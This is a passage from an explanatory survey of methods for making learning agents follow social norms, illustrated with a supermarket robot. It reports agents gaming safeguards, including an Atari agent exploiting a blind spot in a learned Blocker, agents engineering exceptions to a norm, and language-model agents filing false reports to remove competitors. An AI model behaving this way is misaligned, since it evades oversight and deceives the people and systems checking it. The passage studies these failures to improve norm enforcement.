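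Other errors came from overlapping rules. The list included separate rules for pollution above 30%, 35%, 40% and so on, so a cleaner going to work at 40% fits several of them. The method updates each rule as if it were the only one, although ideally accepting one explanation would make the others less necessary. Considering all 68 rules together would mean comparing about $3 \times 10^{20}$ combinations.

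The newcomer also missed a norm because it was hard to follow. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to run after the cleaners to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer put the probability that this norm existed at only about 40%. A supermarket robot could similarly miss the norm of returning trolleys if the trolley bay was usually full.

Wrong inferences can spread when learners watch one another. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan put three newcomers together with no experienced agents. Each sometimes followed rules it thought might be real, and the others took this as evidence that the rules were real. The group converged on shared norms, many of which served no purpose, such as not moving while facing east. Several robots learning in the same shop might likewise pick up customs that no customer has followed.

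These agents only had to choose from a list of rules. Language-model agents can put a rule into their own words, but Wynn and colleagues found that they copy harmless quirks along with the enforced norm.

### Learning from other people's sanctions

Sanctions can help distinguish norms from habits. If customers object when someone pushes in but not when someone leaves without a basket, the robot has good reason to treat only the first as a violation. Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that learn from sanctions against anyone in the group. Each agent has a *classifier*, a neural network that uses what the potential punisher can see to estimate the probability of a sanction.

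The classifier learns from a shared record of every moment when one agent was close enough to punish another. Each record holds the context $c$ and an outcome $z$, which is 1 if a punishment followed and 0 if not. Over $M$ such moments, training reduces the classifier's average error:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum \Big[z \log \Psi(c) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi(c)\big)\Big]$$

$\Psi(c)$ is the estimated probability of a sanction. If someone objects to a queue-jumper, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3, so training raises the estimate.

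The method treats silence as approval, but it can still learn that pushing in is disapproved of in a shop where only one queue-jump in four draws an objection. This is because Vinitsky and colleagues gave punished and unpunished moments equal total weight in training. If 1% of all encounters in the shop drew an objection, the classifier's output for pushing in would be about 0.97, because people object to it far more often than they object to things in general. A classifier that learned the raw frequencies would put the chance of a sanction at 25% and class pushing in as approved.

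The agents use their classifiers to decide whom to punish. An agent gets a small bonus for punishing when its classifier's output is at least 0.5, and a larger penalty for punishing when the output is lower. This encourages each agent to punish what the rest of the group punishes.

Vinitsky and colleagues tried this in two games where agents do better if they all work towards the same goal. In one, 16 agents planted berries in three colours, and berries of each colour grew faster the more of them there were. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. In the other game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. In both games, every agent had an incentive to eat rather than work, and each agent's colour showed what work it had done last.

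In both games, groups with classifiers coordinated better and earned more on average than groups without them, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. But some of these groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred, because chance patterns in early planting and punishing had grown into a norm.

In most runs, every agent had access to every sanction. To test how much this mattered, Vinitsky and colleagues trained each agent's classifier in the pollution game only on sanctions that agent had come across itself. These groups still earned more than groups without classifiers, but less than groups with a shared record, probably because each classifier had fewer examples to learn from. A supermarket robot can observe only the rebukes that happen near it, so it would have the same disadvantage unless shops pooled their records.

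The experiments don't show that this kind of learning reduces violations during training. The classifier taught agents what to punish, but they still learned to comply by reinforcement learning, largely from being punished themselves. The amount of punishment stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game. A robot could use a classifier more directly by applying it to its own options before acting. After seeing a few teenagers told off for pushing in, it would expect a penalty for doing the same, even if it had never tried.

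A robot that learned norms by watching others would also learn from unfair sanctions. The simulated agents sometimes zapped each other when competing for berries, and the classifiers learned from those cases. In a shop, customers might glare at teenagers who are doing nothing wrong. A robot trained on those glares, and rewarded for punishing in line with the group, would start to treat teenagers as violators. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method could settle on harmful or deeply unfair norms.

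### What watching cannot show

The robot will not see people deal with every situation. Suppose one customer in 1,000 collapses in an aisle. A robot that watches 1,000 customers has a 37% chance of never seeing this, in which case it would not learn to stop and leave room for the people helping.

In the apple world, Oldenburg and Tan tested whether norms would survive as old agents died and newcomers replaced them. The prohibition against eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. It applied to everyone all the time, so newcomers had plenty of chances to observe it. The obligations died out, and even lifespans of 600 steps didn't reliably preserve them. The obligations came up less often, and newcomers could learn each one only from agents in the role it applied to. Agents also sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through, which contributed to the loss.

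Sanctions have a similar gap. People rarely shove each other in a supermarket, so the robot will see few rebukes for shoving, perhaps too few to train a classifier. A strongly established norm can therefore leave less evidence than a weak one. Vinitsky and colleagues met a version of this problem when agents stopped doing what the group punished. If the classifiers kept training, the groups' earnings rose early and then fell, possibly because the networks lost the ability to classify behaviour that no longer occurred. The researchers solved this by freezing the classifiers after 50 million steps, but a frozen classifier can't learn a new norm or detect that an old one has changed.

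Treating unobserved actions as forbidden works well for preventing shoving, but less well for helping the customer who has collapsed, because the robot may need to do something it has never seen anyone do.

Other norms may apply to robots but not to people, so a robot can't learn them by watching people. A customer can squeeze past someone in a narrow aisle, but people may object if a heavy machine does the same. They may also expect a robot to give up its place in the queue to a human, which customers don't normally do for each other. Scheutz and Little's rule would not protect people in these cases. It permits whatever the robot has seen people do, so it would permit squeezing past. If the robot had never seen anyone give up a place in the queue, the rule would require it to keep its own.

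In the apple world, a newcomer to a role could at least watch the one other agent that shared it, but the first robot in a shop has no other robot to watch. It will have to learn from what its makers and the customers tell it, or from how people react when it gets something wrong.

Even watching could violate a norm of this kind. Most people don't mind if another shopper looks around while waiting to pay, but they might mind a robot that films everyone in the queue for a day. The robot couldn't learn this from footage of customers glancing at each other.

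## Blocking forbidden actions while the agent learns

If the robot's makers already know a norm, the robot doesn't have to discover it. They can add a *shield*, a separate component that checks each action against a list of stated norms and blocks forbidden actions before the robot carries them out. The robot still learns by trial and error, but only among the permitted actions.

Suppose the robot is waiting near the till behind a woman with a full basket. It can push past her, turn left, turn right, reverse or wait. One step then goes as follows:

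1. The robot's sensors report the state, including the woman in front and the unpaid goods in the robot's basket.
2. The shield translates the state into the terms its norms use, such as "someone is waiting ahead".
3. It tests all five actions. Pushing past breaks the norm on queuing, so the shield removes it.
4. The robot chooses among the other four, either at random or by the highest entry in its table.
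5. It acts, and updates its table as usual.

An epsilon-greedy robot with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ had a 2% chance per step of pushing in, which gives about four violations in 200 steps. With the shield, the robot never pushes in, even on its first step, so the woman keeps her place. The robot's table entry for pushing in stays at zero because it never tries the action.

### Looking ahead

Steering a wide trolley into a crowded aisle bothers nobody until the robot gets stuck there, so checking only the next action would not prevent it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, solve this by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its surroundings. The designer supplies a rough model of how the surroundings can respond to each action, and writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, next or until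 something else happens.

Software marks every state in which a rule is already broken. It then marks every state from which the surroundings could force the agent into a marked one, and repeats this until there is nothing left to mark. If $W$ is the set of unmarked states, the shield permits these actions in state $g$ after observation $l$:

$$\{\,a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\,\}$$

Here $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the next state. The crowded aisle would be outside $W$, so the shield would stop the robot from turning into it.

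Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank still has room.

The valve rule depends on history, so the shield needs a small memory of when the valve last switched. In another of their experiments, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. For "pay before leaving", the shield would similarly track whether the robot is carrying unpaid goods, and remove the exit from its choices until it has paid. But these shields can enforce a rule only if there is a definite moment when the agent breaks it. "Return the trolley eventually" has no such moment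 until somebody adds a deadline, such as closing time.

In a simulated driving task, an unshielded learner was still crashing into walls at the end of training. A learner with a shield, which took two seconds to build, never crashed and learned faster.

A shield can also act after the learner has chosen, replacing a forbidden choice with a permitted one. The designer then has to decide whether the learner should record a penalty for the action it proposed or the reward that the replacement earned. If it records the replacement's reward, the robot might never stop proposing to push in, because the shield turns each proposal into waiting and the robot gets the reward for waiting. A robot that never breaks the norm while shielded may not have learned it. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield must stay on after training, whichever the learner records.

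The separation makes rules easier to change. *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that methods that build rules into a policy have to rebuild it when the rules change, whereas a shield treats the policy as a black box. If the shop started using a different exit, an engineer could update the shield overnight.

### Allowing some risk

If a shield guarded against everything customers might possibly do, the robot could never enter the shop. Probabilistic shields instead permit an action if the risk of a later violation is low enough. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested risk limits of 1% and 0.1% on an agent that could slip into lava. With either limit, the agent committed only a few violations during training. An unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

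Small risks still add up over many steps. A *violation budget* limits the total instead. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected number of violations is at most $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \omega_t\Big] \le d$$

One common method adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ automatically. After an episode with $V$ violations, it sets

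$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(V - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment. The driving agent in the first section went on stopping in the road until $\lambda$ exceeded 40. With a budget of zero, a starting penalty of 10, $\eta = 5$ and one violation per episode, $\lambda$ would pass 40 after the seventh violation. The designer no longer has to guess the right penalty, but the agent finds it by overspending the budget. This method therefore discourages violations without preventing them.

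A stricter design would track how much of the budget the agent had used and block risky actions once it was gone. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) mentions related work on policies that take their own safety budget into account. In either design, much depends on what counts against the budget. If sanctions are what count, a robot that pushes in only ahead of people who never complain will never use any of it.

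### Shields that change during learning

A probabilistic shield calculates risks from the probability that each action leads to each outcome, and in a new shop nobody knows those probabilities. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate them while the agent learns. The designer still specifies which states are unsafe and which outcomes are possible. The agent counts how often each outcome occurs, and the software rebuilds the shield from the counts every 1,000 episodes.

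Early on, the estimates are wide ranges. Suppose an action has somewhere between a 10% and a 30% chance of ending badly, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. The cautious shield can get stuck because it blocks untried harmless actions along with dangerous ones, and a blocked action produces no new data. When Brorholt and colleagues made the agent explore only inside the shield, it missed better routes in two of their five simulated environments.

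They therefore apply the shield only to the agent's deliberate choices and let the random draws include blocked actions. With their exploration rate of 5%, a supermarket robot with five actions would still shove somebody about twice in 200 steps. That may be acceptable for a norm about which door to use, but not for one that protects people from injury.

In most of the five environments, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents whose shield had the true probabilities. In one environment, the agent earned more by flying closer to a gravity well. After training without a shield, its policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it was unsafe in about 4%, but its reward fell from 30 to 8. An agent whose shield had the true probabilities was about as safe and earned 20, so more than half of the lost reward came from not knowing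 the probabilities.

The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose danger came later. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When it looked 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe.

Other researchers revise shields in different ways. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and Platzer, 2025) lets experts write a shield that permits more as the agent learns about its surroundings, with a mathematical guarantee on the risk. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that detects when the surroundings break one of its assumptions, for example that people in a queue never step backwards. The system then repairs its written specification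 and rebuilds the shield. All three shields can learn how customers move, but people still define at the start what the agent must avoid, so the shields do not learn what customers object to.

### Exceptions and conflicts

Temporal logic suits rules like "never hit a wall", but social norms have exceptions and conflict with each other. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld uses a "normative supervisor" built on a logic for obligations and permissions. At each step, the supervisor turns the state into a list of facts, combines them with the norms, and has a theorem prover work out which actions the norms forbid. It works without a model of how the world will respond, so it can't look ahead.

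The designer can rank the norms. If giving way to a wheelchair outranks keeping a metre from other shoppers, the robot may squeeze past someone to clear the way. The designer can also define abstract terms by example. In Neufeld's simplified Pac-Man game, the only norm is that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a person isn't benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.

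Sometimes every available action breaks a norm. A look-ahead shield avoids such states if its model is right, but the model may have left something out, such as a child running in front of the robot. When no action complies, Neufeld's supervisor scores each action by how much of the norm system it violates and permits only the least bad. Brorholt and colleagues' method similarly falls back on the safest action and any that are almost as safe.

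The supervisor can filter out forbidden actions, or it can let the agent act and penalise violations during training. Neufeld compared the two, training agents for 9,000 games and testing them for 1,000. The norm forbade eating ghosts, but eating one earned extra points, so the agents had a reason to break it.

| Training | Filter during tests | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
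| Ordinary rewards | Off | 0.851 | 68.5% |
| Rewards and penalties | Off | 0.142 | 82.0% |
| Ordinary rewards | On | 0 | 46.6% |
| Rewards and penalties | On | 0.001 | 86.3% |

Penalties alone removed five-sixths of the violations. The filter removed all of them, but an agent that had trained without penalties then played badly, because the filter kept interrupting plans that depended on eating ghosts. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns only at the gate that it can't cross private land, and has to turn back. Combining penalties with the filter worked best, with a single accidental violation in 1,000 games, when Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as it turned blue. These figures come from tests after training, so they exclude the ghosts that the penalised agents ate while learning.

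### Restraining bolts

A *restraining bolt*, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars, attaches points to rules written in temporal logic but doesn't block any actions. The original version rewards the agent for complying. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that this can teach an agent to waste time.

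Their example is a merchant who gathers goods to sell at a market and must not cut wood. An agent that earns $r$ points for every step on which it isn't cutting wood can collect them by standing still. With a typical discount factor of 0.9, they calculate that $r$ must exceed 103 before the merchant gives up the profit from the wood. But $r$ must be below 60, or the merchant will stand still instead of going to market, so no value of $r$ meets both conditions. A supermarket robot that earned points for every second without pushing into the queue might likewise never reach the till.

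Neufeld and colleagues therefore changed the bolt to penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. Each rule has its own small memory, as in a shield, and its own penalty. An exception gives back the points lost to a penalty. For example, the merchant loses 100 points for cutting wood, but gets them back if it isn't carrying any wood yet. It learned to cut wood exactly once. When it had to reach the market by sunset, it learned to take a shorter and less profitable route.

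Separate penalties also help with norms that apply only after the agent has broken another one. Suppose the robot ought to return its trolley to the bay or, failing that, leave it against a wall. Neufeld's supervisor, when used to give penalties, would give the same penalty for leaving the trolley against the wall as for leaving it in the middle of the aisle. With a bolt, the penalty for leaving it in the aisle is larger. In the merchant game, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 if it was attacked there and didn't surrender its goods. It had to pass through one dangerous area, where it surrendered its goods, and it went round the next.

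The researchers set these penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, they made each norm a separate objective, partly because norms were hard to rank with the earlier bolts, which also needed retraining whenever a norm changed. Both versions only discourage violations, so the agent still commits some while it learns. The 2024 paper shows the merchant's routes after 5,000 training episodes but does not report how many violations occurred during training.

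### A person with a veto

Some norms are hard to write down but easy to recognise. A shop assistant who couldn't define "too close" in centimetres could still stop the robot in time. Saunders and colleagues, whose Atari agents never stopped causing catastrophes despite penalties, also tried having a person block actions. For the first 4.5 hours of training, the person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over.

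In Pong and Space Invaders there were no catastrophes, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the catastrophe. The third game, Road Runner, was harder. Saunders and colleagues counted every death on the first level as a catastrophe, but dying at the right moment let the agent replay the level for more points. After 16 million frames, an agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and it died there repeatedly. Correcting mistakes in the training labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to one in 10,000 frames. Without oversight, the rate was one in 200.

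The method also takes up a lot of somebody's time. The researchers estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of examples the Blocker needs. For Pong this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once an agent has learned to behave, $\rho$ rises to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 111 days. A well-behaved robot would thus need far more supervision to produce a reliable Blocker than a reckless one.

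A veto also works only if the person can see the violation coming. In these experiments, a player could avoid every catastrophe at the last moment. An assistant could stop the robot from bumping into someone, but might not notice in time that it was about to block an aisle.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) aims to reduce the human work of supervising robots that learn in the real world. While the robot learns, a second agent learns when to take over, what to do instead, and when to hand back control. A person remains available as a backup.

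*Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, by Alkoby, Rath and Stone, proposes that people use one feedback channel to rate how well an agent is doing its task and another to mark actions as unacceptable. With a single channel, the agent can't tell whether a low score means that it was slow or rude. The proposed agent would learn two models, one of effectiveness and one of acceptability. It would check the action it expected to be most effective against the acceptability model and, if that action was rejected, try the next best. One example is a robot that must learn whether to crowd to the front of a queue. People give this feedback after the robot has acted, so the feedback can prevent a repeat but not the first violation. The paper describes the design but reports no experiment.

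### Arranging for a norm not to apply

An agent that must obey the norm can still exploit its exceptions to get the reward. Suppose the shop lets anyone with frozen food go to the front of the queue on hot days. The robot could pick up a bag of frozen peas that nobody had ordered and go straight to the till. A shield would permit every step, and a monitor would count no violations.

In his doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. He compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed out for walks. One of his examples is a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, which makes it late, and then speeds.

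To remedy this, the agent tracks violations and also learns how likely each action is to bring an exception into force. It counts as responsible for the exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. When it is responsible, it separately estimates how often it will go on to do what the norm would otherwise forbid.

In the simplest version, the agent considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations. Among those, it keeps the ones that take least advantage of exceptions it caused, and then it chooses between them by reward. Because the order is strict, the robot would not use the trick with the peas, however much time it saved. But if a customer really had ordered peas, the robot would buy them and still wait its turn unnecessarily.

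Alcaraz tested this version and two more elaborate ones on six small examples. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of them. The simplest version was correct in four. In one of its failures, an obstacle blocked a road, and the car used the exception for blocked roads to drive on the pavement, although there was a longer legal route. The second version ranks reaching the goal above complying in general, and both above reward. It took the longer route and was correct in five examples. The third also lets the agent benefit from an exception that arose while it was pursuing another legitimate goal, as with the peas that somebody ordered, and it was correct in all six.

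These worlds are tiny and fully predictable, and Alcaraz decided what counted as correct. The two better versions need the designer to specify the agent's goals. All three learn their estimates by acting, so an agent may try the trick before it learns to avoid it. Alcaraz also notes that agents could help each other. If a second robot dropped the peas into the first one's basket, the first would not be responsible for the exception.

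### Norms that nobody has written down

All these methods need someone who already knows the norm, either a designer who writes it down or a person who recognises a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of shielding is that it needs some model of which actions are unsafe, and they argue that this is unavoidable. The twelve norms in Scheutz and Little's simulated supermarket leave out queuing, so a shield built from them would let the robot push in front of others, and its log would record no violations.

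Blocking known violations can even make unknown ones more common. Suppose a robot has five actions and picks one at random on 10% of steps to explore. The shield blocks shoving but permits pushing in, because nobody gave it a rule about queues. With only four actions left to choose from, the robot's chance of pushing in at random rises from 2% to 2.5% per step. Over 200 steps, that means pushing in five times on average instead of four.

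An engineer can still use the first objection to improve a shield. The Q-learning robot had to push in at least once in each of its 240 states near the till. If the engineer adds a rule against pushing in after the first complaint, it covers all 240 states, and the engineer can add the same rule to the shield of every other robot in the fleet. The engineer first has to work out from the complaint which norm the robot broke, and this is hard when a customer only glares.

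## Charging the agent for the harm it causes

A shield works only if somebody knows which actions to forbid. Sometimes the robot's makers don't know whether customers have a norm against an action but can estimate how much it would hurt them. They can then make the robot count that harm as its own loss, so that it tries something new only when the knowledge is worth the harm. Suppose the robot would gain $G$ in total if an untried action turned out to be acceptable, and it thinks the chance of this is $q$. It should try the action if

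$$q\,G > \mathbb{E}[H(s,a)]$$

where the right side is the expected harm to everyone the trial affects.

For example, leaving by the left-hand door might save the robot 10 seconds on each of 300 trips, or 50 minutes in total. If there is an even chance that nobody minds, the expected saving from trying it is 25 minutes, and the likely harm is a moment's annoyance. Shoving through the queue might save the same amount of time, but if there is only a 1% chance that people accept it, the expected saving is half a minute, and somebody could break a hip. Raising the penalty $\lambda$ deterred the robot from both experiments equally. With an estimate of harm, the robot can try the door and avoid shoving through the queue, provided it applies the rule to its exploratory choices instead of making them at random.

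### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave an agent extra reward for leaving the world in a good state for whoever comes next. Their method uses value functions. A value function $V$ gives the total future reward that somebody can expect from each state. The agent doesn't know exactly who will come next or what they will want, so it has a set of possible value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each. When it finishes its task in state $s'$, its reward is

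$$\alpha_1\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Before then, it receives only the first term. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects.

Suppose the supermarket robot can save 2 points by leaving its trolley on the wheelchair ramp, and there is a 10% chance that the next visitor uses a wheelchair and would lose 30 points. With both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, other people would lose 3 points on average, which is more than the robot would save, so it moves the trolley even if nobody sees it or complains.

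Alamdari and colleagues also describe a cautious version that uses only the worst of the possible value functions. A robot using this version would give up almost 30 points to keep the ramp clear, however unlikely a wheelchair user was. Another version lowers the agent's reward when it leaves people worse off than they were at the start, but doesn't raise the reward when it leaves them better off. This version suits a robot that should avoid doing harm but has no duty to help.

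In one experiment, two agents in a small grid world each had to make a box. They needed wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory, and lost a point for every step. The second agent followed a fixed routine, while the first learned with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and different values of $\alpha_2$. Both agents acted at the same time, so the first received a share of the second's reward as it went along.

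| Weight on the other agent ($\alpha_2$) | What the first agent learned | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. A very small amount of concern therefore prevents most of the harm. When $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which leaves their combined score unchanged.

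Too much concern for one person can also hurt another. In a second example, three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. The learner walks around the garden when it puts a weight of 1 on the owner, but at a weight of 10 it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too.

These results describe behaviour after training. The extra reward changes what the agent learns to prefer, but an epsilon-greedy learner would still sometimes walk off with the key while learning. The designers have to supply the value functions, and Alamdari and colleagues don't address where realistic ones would come from. They do mention that people's gains and losses may be on different scales, so adding them up can be misleading. They also mention that because the charge arrives only when the agent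 finishes, an agent that expects a large one may prefer never to finish.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) applies a similar idea before the agent acts. The agent imagines how an action would change the estimated values of various states, compared with doing nothing for that step, and receives a penalty based on the average of the negative changes. This comparison avoids penalizing the agent for changes that somebody else caused. It also means that doing nothing is never penalized, so a robot already parked on the ramp would receive no penalty for staying there.

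In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues present their approach as a way for an agent to respect people with different values. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty for harm on language-model agents that do favours for one team that may harm another, absent team. In cases designed as traps, the penalty reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Automatic reports of the errors that earlier favours had caused showed some promise in helping agents find safer ways to grant favours.

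### Paying for other people's losses

The caring coefficients depend on a designer's judgement of how much each person's loss should count. Economists have developed a way to set the charge from what people themselves say. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, survey how learning agents could use it. At each step, everyone submits a number for how much they would value each possible action. A central mechanism picks the action $a^*$ with the highest total value, and then charges each participant $i$ the *Clarke pivot payment*:

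$$p_i = \max_b W_{-i}(b) - W_{-i}(a^*)$$

Here $W_{-i}(b)$ is the total value that everyone except $i$ puts on action $b$. The first term is the highest total the others could have had if $i$'s wishes had been ignored, and the second is the total they actually get. The difference is how much $i$'s participation reduces their total.

Suppose the robot could run a test to learn whether it can pass close to people, and the test would take 2 points from each of two bystanders. Together the bystanders would get −4 instead of 0, so the robot is charged 4. The test is worth running if its value to the robot is 5, but not if it is 3.

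| | Test worth 3 | Test worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of testing | 3 − 4 = −1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Does the test go ahead? | No | Yes |
| Robot's payment | 0 | 4 |
| Each bystander's payment | 1 | 0 |
| Robot's final position | 0 | 1 |
| Each bystander's final position | −1 | −2 |

The payments discourage lying. If the robot claimed that the test worth 3 was worth 5, the test would go ahead, and the robot would pay 4 for something worth 3. If a bystander exaggerated her loss from 2 to 4 to block the test worth 5, she would have to pay 3 to avoid losing 2.

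But the bystanders do badly in both columns. When the test goes ahead, the robot pays its 4 points to the mechanism, so the people it disturbed receive nothing. When the test doesn't go ahead, each bystander pays 1 point, because the test would have happened if her loss hadn't counted. The usual guarantee that nobody ends up worse off applies only if nobody puts a negative value on any outcome, and bystanders generally put a negative value on the experiment.

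Ng and colleagues discuss a similar oddity in a sale, where the payment rule charges a seller for keeping her own goods. One solution is to charge nobody if nothing changes hands. In the supermarket, nobody would then pay when the robot doesn't test. When the robot runs the test worth 5 points, it would still pay 4, but each bystander would receive 3, leaving the robot and both bystanders 1 point better off than without the test. The shop would have to supply the other 2 points, since the bystanders receive 6 in total and the robot pays only 4.

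### When nobody knows the loss yet

Charging the robot 4 requires knowing that each bystander would lose 2, which is often what the robot is trying to learn. If it estimates that passing close bothers each person by only half a point, it expects a charge of 1 and runs a test worth 3 that does 4 points of harm. Asking people helps, but a customer may not know how much she minds a heavy machine passing her elbow until one does.

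*VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) presents a mechanism for people who learn the value of an outcome only by experiencing it. In each round, the mechanism chooses an outcome and charges all the participants, who then report how the outcome went for them. This makes it a *bandit* problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly and sees only the results of the options it picks. The researchers had in mind businesses that rent computing power or buy advertising slots.

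They measure regret separately for total welfare, for the participants and for the seller who runs the mechanism. They prove that under any method, at least one of the three must grow at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, and their own algorithm comes close to that limit. Ignoring constants, regret at this rate is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The guarantees that participants will report truthfully and won't lose by taking part hold only approximately, and improve on average over many rounds.

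This is useful where the same participants meet repeatedly and each loss is small. It helps much less in a supermarket, because the mechanism still has to impose an outcome on people to learn how much that outcome harms them, and a tourist who shops there once won't benefit when the average loss later falls.

Ng and colleagues describe another method for longer sequences of actions, where the mechanism has to estimate, for each participant, how well the others would have done without them. It gathers the data in an initial exploration phase that ignores rewards. In a shop, that phase could include many of the violations the charge was supposed to prevent.

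Even a correct charge may permit a lot of harm if the robot's gains are large. Suppose that 3,000 robots can learn from one test, and the lesson is worth 5 points to each. The test is then worth 15,000 points, while the charge is still 4. One shared test is much better than 3,000 separate ones, but a fleet could also come out ahead on tests that hurt people badly, even after the charge. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that, in a similar but extreme case, their charges would not restrain a superintelligent agent whose welfare outweighed everyone else's.

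### Reports from other agents

A system can let participants report violations and then penalize the violator, instead of estimating harm in advance. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this on language-model agents in three simulated settings. In one, agents marketed products on social media and competed for votes from simulated users; in another, they ran rival chatbots; and in the third, they fished in a shared lake that could run out of fish. The agents' instructions included the norms, such as not making deceptive claims about products. Agents could report each other, and any agent the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the run.

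Each run had 15 rounds, and half of the agents were bad actors. The researchers had trained some of these on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They instructed others to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints or explicit directions to abuse the reporting system.

Under the simplest rule, any report removed its target, and the bad actors used this to eliminate competitors. In the social media and chatbot settings, the specially trained models filed many false reports, although nobody had taught them to, and compliant agents disappeared nearly as fast as violators. In the fishing setting, the same models' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that self-interest explains the difference, because removing any competitor helps an agent win votes, but removing a competitor protects the lake only if that competitor overfishes.

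The researchers then tried better rules. A small language model could check each report before anyone was removed. The system could also remove reporters whose accusations failed the check, or track each agent's reliability and give more weight to reports from reliable agents. The best all-round rule used a reliability score that falls faster with each false report:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}$$

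Here $v$ is the number of reports that passed the check, $f$ is the number that failed, and $k$ sets the severity of the penalty. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. With $k = 3$, one false report lowers the score to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. The system checks an accusation only when the scores of the agents making it add up to at least 2/3, so it soon stops checking accusations that a habitual liar makes alone.

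The table gives the results for the specially trained bad actors. The score compares the removal of violators with that of compliant agents. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove reporters who are wrong | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
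| Weigh reports by reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing mistaken reporters did worse than chance in the chatbot setting because it punished honest mistakes as harshly as lies. The rule with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor.

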